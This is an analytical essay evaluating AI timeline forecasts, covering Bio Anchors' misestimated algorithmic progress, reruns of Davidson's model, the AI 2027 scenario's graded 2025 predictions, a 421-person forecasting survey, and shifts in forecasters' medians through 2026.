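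A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs, it reaches the requirement in 30 years, in 2050. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gets there in less than 12 years, around 2032.

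### The input that went wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the Bio Anchors forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra and Davidson had both been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. Their smaller mistake was ignoring that training runs would get longer, and their large one was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

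Cotra had written in 2020 that this was the input she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a goal nobody has reached. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Compared with pushing the frontier, matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left.

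Using the paper's figure of 70% a year unchanged would not have fixed the forecast, because on a logarithmic scale 70% is only about a third of the way from 30% to 200%. Cotra had also capped total algorithmic improvement after 2020 at 2 to 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor. At 200% a year, algorithms improve by 3 OOMs in a little over six years, so correcting the rate without raising the cap would have made algorithmic progress in the forecast stop in about 2026 for some anchors.

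Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 may be a slip, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute, and multiplying that by 3.0 for algorithms gives about 10.7. His comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which used data from Epoch AI. Crox puts the model's predicted growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the actual growth at about 12-fold.

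### Running Davidson's model again

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox changed two things, only one of which was a measured input. The table gives the model's date for full automation of the economy after each change.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
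| Lower compute requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. He then used Davidson's distance of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation to estimate the compute needed for 100%. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to base on data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035, some of which assume that growth will slow.

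The corrected inputs account for roughly half of the shift, and moving the threshold accounts for the rest. Davidson had already shown that such a change could bring the date forward by a decade. If users can move a model's threshold by nearly four orders of magnitude based on a rough judgement about current AI, the model will usually produce a date that seems sensible to them.

There is also no outcome yet to compare the 2030 forecast with. Alexander says that it "matches the current vibes", which only shows that it agrees with other forecasts. Events have slightly tested Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI could automate all tasks by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, the leading released models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

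### Does the correction vindicate the method?

Cotra assumed that progress would be smooth, that it would come mostly from compute, and that better algorithms would multiply the effect of compute. Alexander argues that all of these assumptions held up, and that correcting the estimated growth of compute and algorithmic progress would have produced a remarkably good forecast for 2020. He concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", but that the forecast was still worth far more than refusing to make one.

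He is less impressed by how Cotra handled uncertainty. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised the model for treating inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. A range might have shown that algorithmic progress was the input to worry about. The blogger nostalgebraist had also singled out that input, after noticing how little research Cotra said she had done on it.

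Critics of Alexander's essay dispute almost every part of this. Yudkowsky had objected at the time that some new method would upset the calculation, as had happened with earlier predictions about technology. Alexander replies that this hasn't happened, and that reasoning models are too minor a change to matter over 12 OOMs. One critic answers that reasoning models are just the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 2 OOMs more than the last, so much of its improvement came from something other than training compute. A defender of Cotra responds that extra thinking time gave a one-off gain of about two years and soon costs more than hiring people, so training compute still matters most in the long run.

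They also disagree about the anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The critic compares this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth by averaging in one scenario with the Second Coming and another with helpful aliens. The average may be sensible, but anyone who saw how the economist got it would stop trusting the economist. I think the comparison is unfair to the middle anchors, which rest on assumptions that people can argue about, but the comparison is a good reason not to count the average as a success.

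A commenter on the essay makes the more damaging suggestion that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input to keep the date socially acceptable. Alexander doubts this, because Hernandez and Brown's paper was almost the only evidence available and left little room for choice. The commenter replies that when Cotra later shortened her forecast to 2040, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The model therefore had plenty of other inputs that could have changed the date.

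Kokotajlo's experience can support either side. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to what seemed right to him, and getting a median of about 2030. That suggests the model's structure could produce an early date without hindsight. But two careful people also got dates 20 years apart from the same spreadsheet, so the forecast depended mostly on the parameters. Kokotajlo accepts that people often fit models to their intuitions, but says that working with this model changed his.

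### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can learn more from a prediction that also covers the years before the milestone. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making the prediction, but says that more precise definitions and some intermediate predictions would have been better. The AI 2027 scenario includes many intermediate predictions. Lifland told AXRP that vague stories are more likely to be true, but that his group saw value in specific hypotheses even if each one was unlikely.

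The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where a pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had leading companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after publication, which by simple division is a pace of a third.

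Overall, the group put the pace at about 65%. In August 2026, it raised the range to 70–90% and used 75% to project a date. The scenario was published in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the projection treats coding as automated at the start of 2027:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.6

That is the summer of 2027. In the scenario itself, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and starting from that date gives late 2027 instead.

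The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% in February, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The formula converts 58% to spring 2028 and 84% to spring 2027. The individual figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because its main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI, not how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, since averaging individual predictions bases nearly half of the grade on the easiest part of the forecast.

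Time horizons are either on schedule or well behind, depending on which version of the forecast they are compared with. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the graph originally published contained an error and showed faster growth, and METR's horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. The corrected curve is the better test of the model, though the published one is more useful for checking what readers were told to expect.

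Coding benchmarks were further behind. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid 2025. The actual increase, to 74.5%, was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

The grade for uplift is harder to interpret. It was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, which left its estimate for the end of the year about equal to its original estimate for the start. A low grade can therefore reflect a wrong starting point, even if growth since then has been as fast as predicted. In November 2026, after METR's estimate for Anthropic, the group judged the research speedup from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario, although uplift had been one of its slowest measures in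 August.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up. By August, the AI Futures Project had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, which removed a bad miss on the benchmarks but also some good results on compute. It had also started to grade public and internal uplift separately.

The projection also assumes that real progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. In February, the group expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which the August formula doesn't account for. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029, and allowing for the slowdown moved it to between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

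Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were accurate. Coding agents became useful but unreliable, as predicted, and found users more easily than personal assistants did. The group admits that some of its descriptions of how companies train AI were already true at publication, so they don't test its ability to forecast. The scenario gave the top company a lead of three to nine months, but the real lead was no more than about two. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China did not merge its AI projects into one national effort, as far as the group knows, and leading American companies had not secured themselves against sophisticated criminals and insiders.

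### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

In a broader test, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
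| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as AI 2027 had done. According to Epoch AI, all the models it has tested together solve 87% of the problems, and the median forecast was that a single model would solve slightly more than that.

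The revenue forecast was about half of the true figure, partly because the question gave OpenAI's revenue as $4.7 billion, which was out of date. That was the revenue in August 2024, and by the end of the year it was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters reached $16 billion by multiplying the figure they saw by 3.4, the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. In that case, the outdated figure explains about half of the miss in proportional terms, and the rest comes from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

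Forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average squared error was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

The most useful result for takeoff models is that the half of forecasters who expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. The small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, and so date a milestone decades apart, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Success at forecasting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence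 that someone's date for a milestone is right.

### How the medians moved

Since April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland have published several forecasts of when coding will be automated. The table gives their own medians, which include any adjustments they made to the model's output.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Close to the scenario's 2027 when writing began | 2030 | |
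| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | About 2032 | New model and new milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | New data, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new ways of setting the threshold |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, which must also be an Automated Coder | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

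In 2025, forecasts moved to later dates mostly because of corrections to the model. Evidence about AI accounted for only about 0.6 years of the five-year change in the model's own date. The difference in dates understates the move, because the milestone also changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is easier to build, so its date should have been earlier, all else equal, but Lifland's was two years later.

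The April 2026 changes relied more on evidence. The AI Futures Project added results for three new models, switched to METR's updated tasks, and lowered its estimate of the doubling time for horizons. Kokotajlo's lower threshold was partly a judgement call. The August changes mostly affected the method and hardly moved the dates. In November, one new estimate about one company moved Lifland's date by about three years, more than all the previous year's data had.

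Newspapers oversimplified the earlier changes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that articles by the Guardian, the Independent and others contained substantial errors. Some compared the group's old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year is well before its median, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Articles also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's parameters.

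In April 2025, the two versions of Lifland's model had medians of 2027 and December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He set his own forecast at 2030 because the model might contain mistakes. It did contain mistakes, and in August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, however, he expected an AI even more capable than the superhuman coder in 2027, which makes the model's original dates look closer than 2030. If coding is automated in 2027 or 2028, the original model will have been nearly right about the date, despite a bug in its code and too much early speedup from AI.

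### What events have not tested

All these checks concern the period before AI takes over its own development. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything up to the Automated Coder, but one thinks each later doubling of research output will take 22% less time than the last, and the other thinks it will take 20% more. Their predictions will be nearly the same for 2025 and 2026 but very different for superintelligence. Even if AI 2027 scored 100% on every measure so far, that would be little evidence about which forecaster is right.

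A few of the later parameters can be measured early. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly research taste improves. But the evaluation covers AI at around human level, and the model also depends on how taste improves far above that level. Nobody can yet measure how many years people would need to get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence, or how much a million extra researchers would achieve without more chips.

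Wide intervals reflect real uncertainty, but they make a forecast hard to contradict. Lifland's original 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from October 2025 to 2039, which includes every median that he or Kokotajlo has published since. Even the outcome at the end of 2027 will be weak evidence for or against the corrections to the original model. The version with a median in 2027 gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by then, which fell to 30% after corrections. If none arrives, that will favour the corrected version by only 1.6 to 1 (70% against 45%), and if one does, that will favour the original by 1.8 to 1.

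The outcome would be a stronger test for someone who gave a 5% chance. If no superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the evidence would favor that person's forecast over the same original version by about 2 to 1. If one does arrive, it would favor the original version by 11 to 1. An arrival by then would therefore be stronger evidence about which forecast was better than no arrival would be.

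Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Not all of its earlier medians assumed this, so the old and new ones may not be comparable. The assumption also makes the new forecasts harder to check. Suppose the median is mid 2028, a government restricts large training runs for a year, and the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030. If the restriction delayed the milestone by a full year, the forecast was about six months too early. If companies used the year to improve their algorithms and lost only three months, the forecast was more than a year too early. To grade the forecast, someone would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without the restriction, which probably means using a takeoff model.
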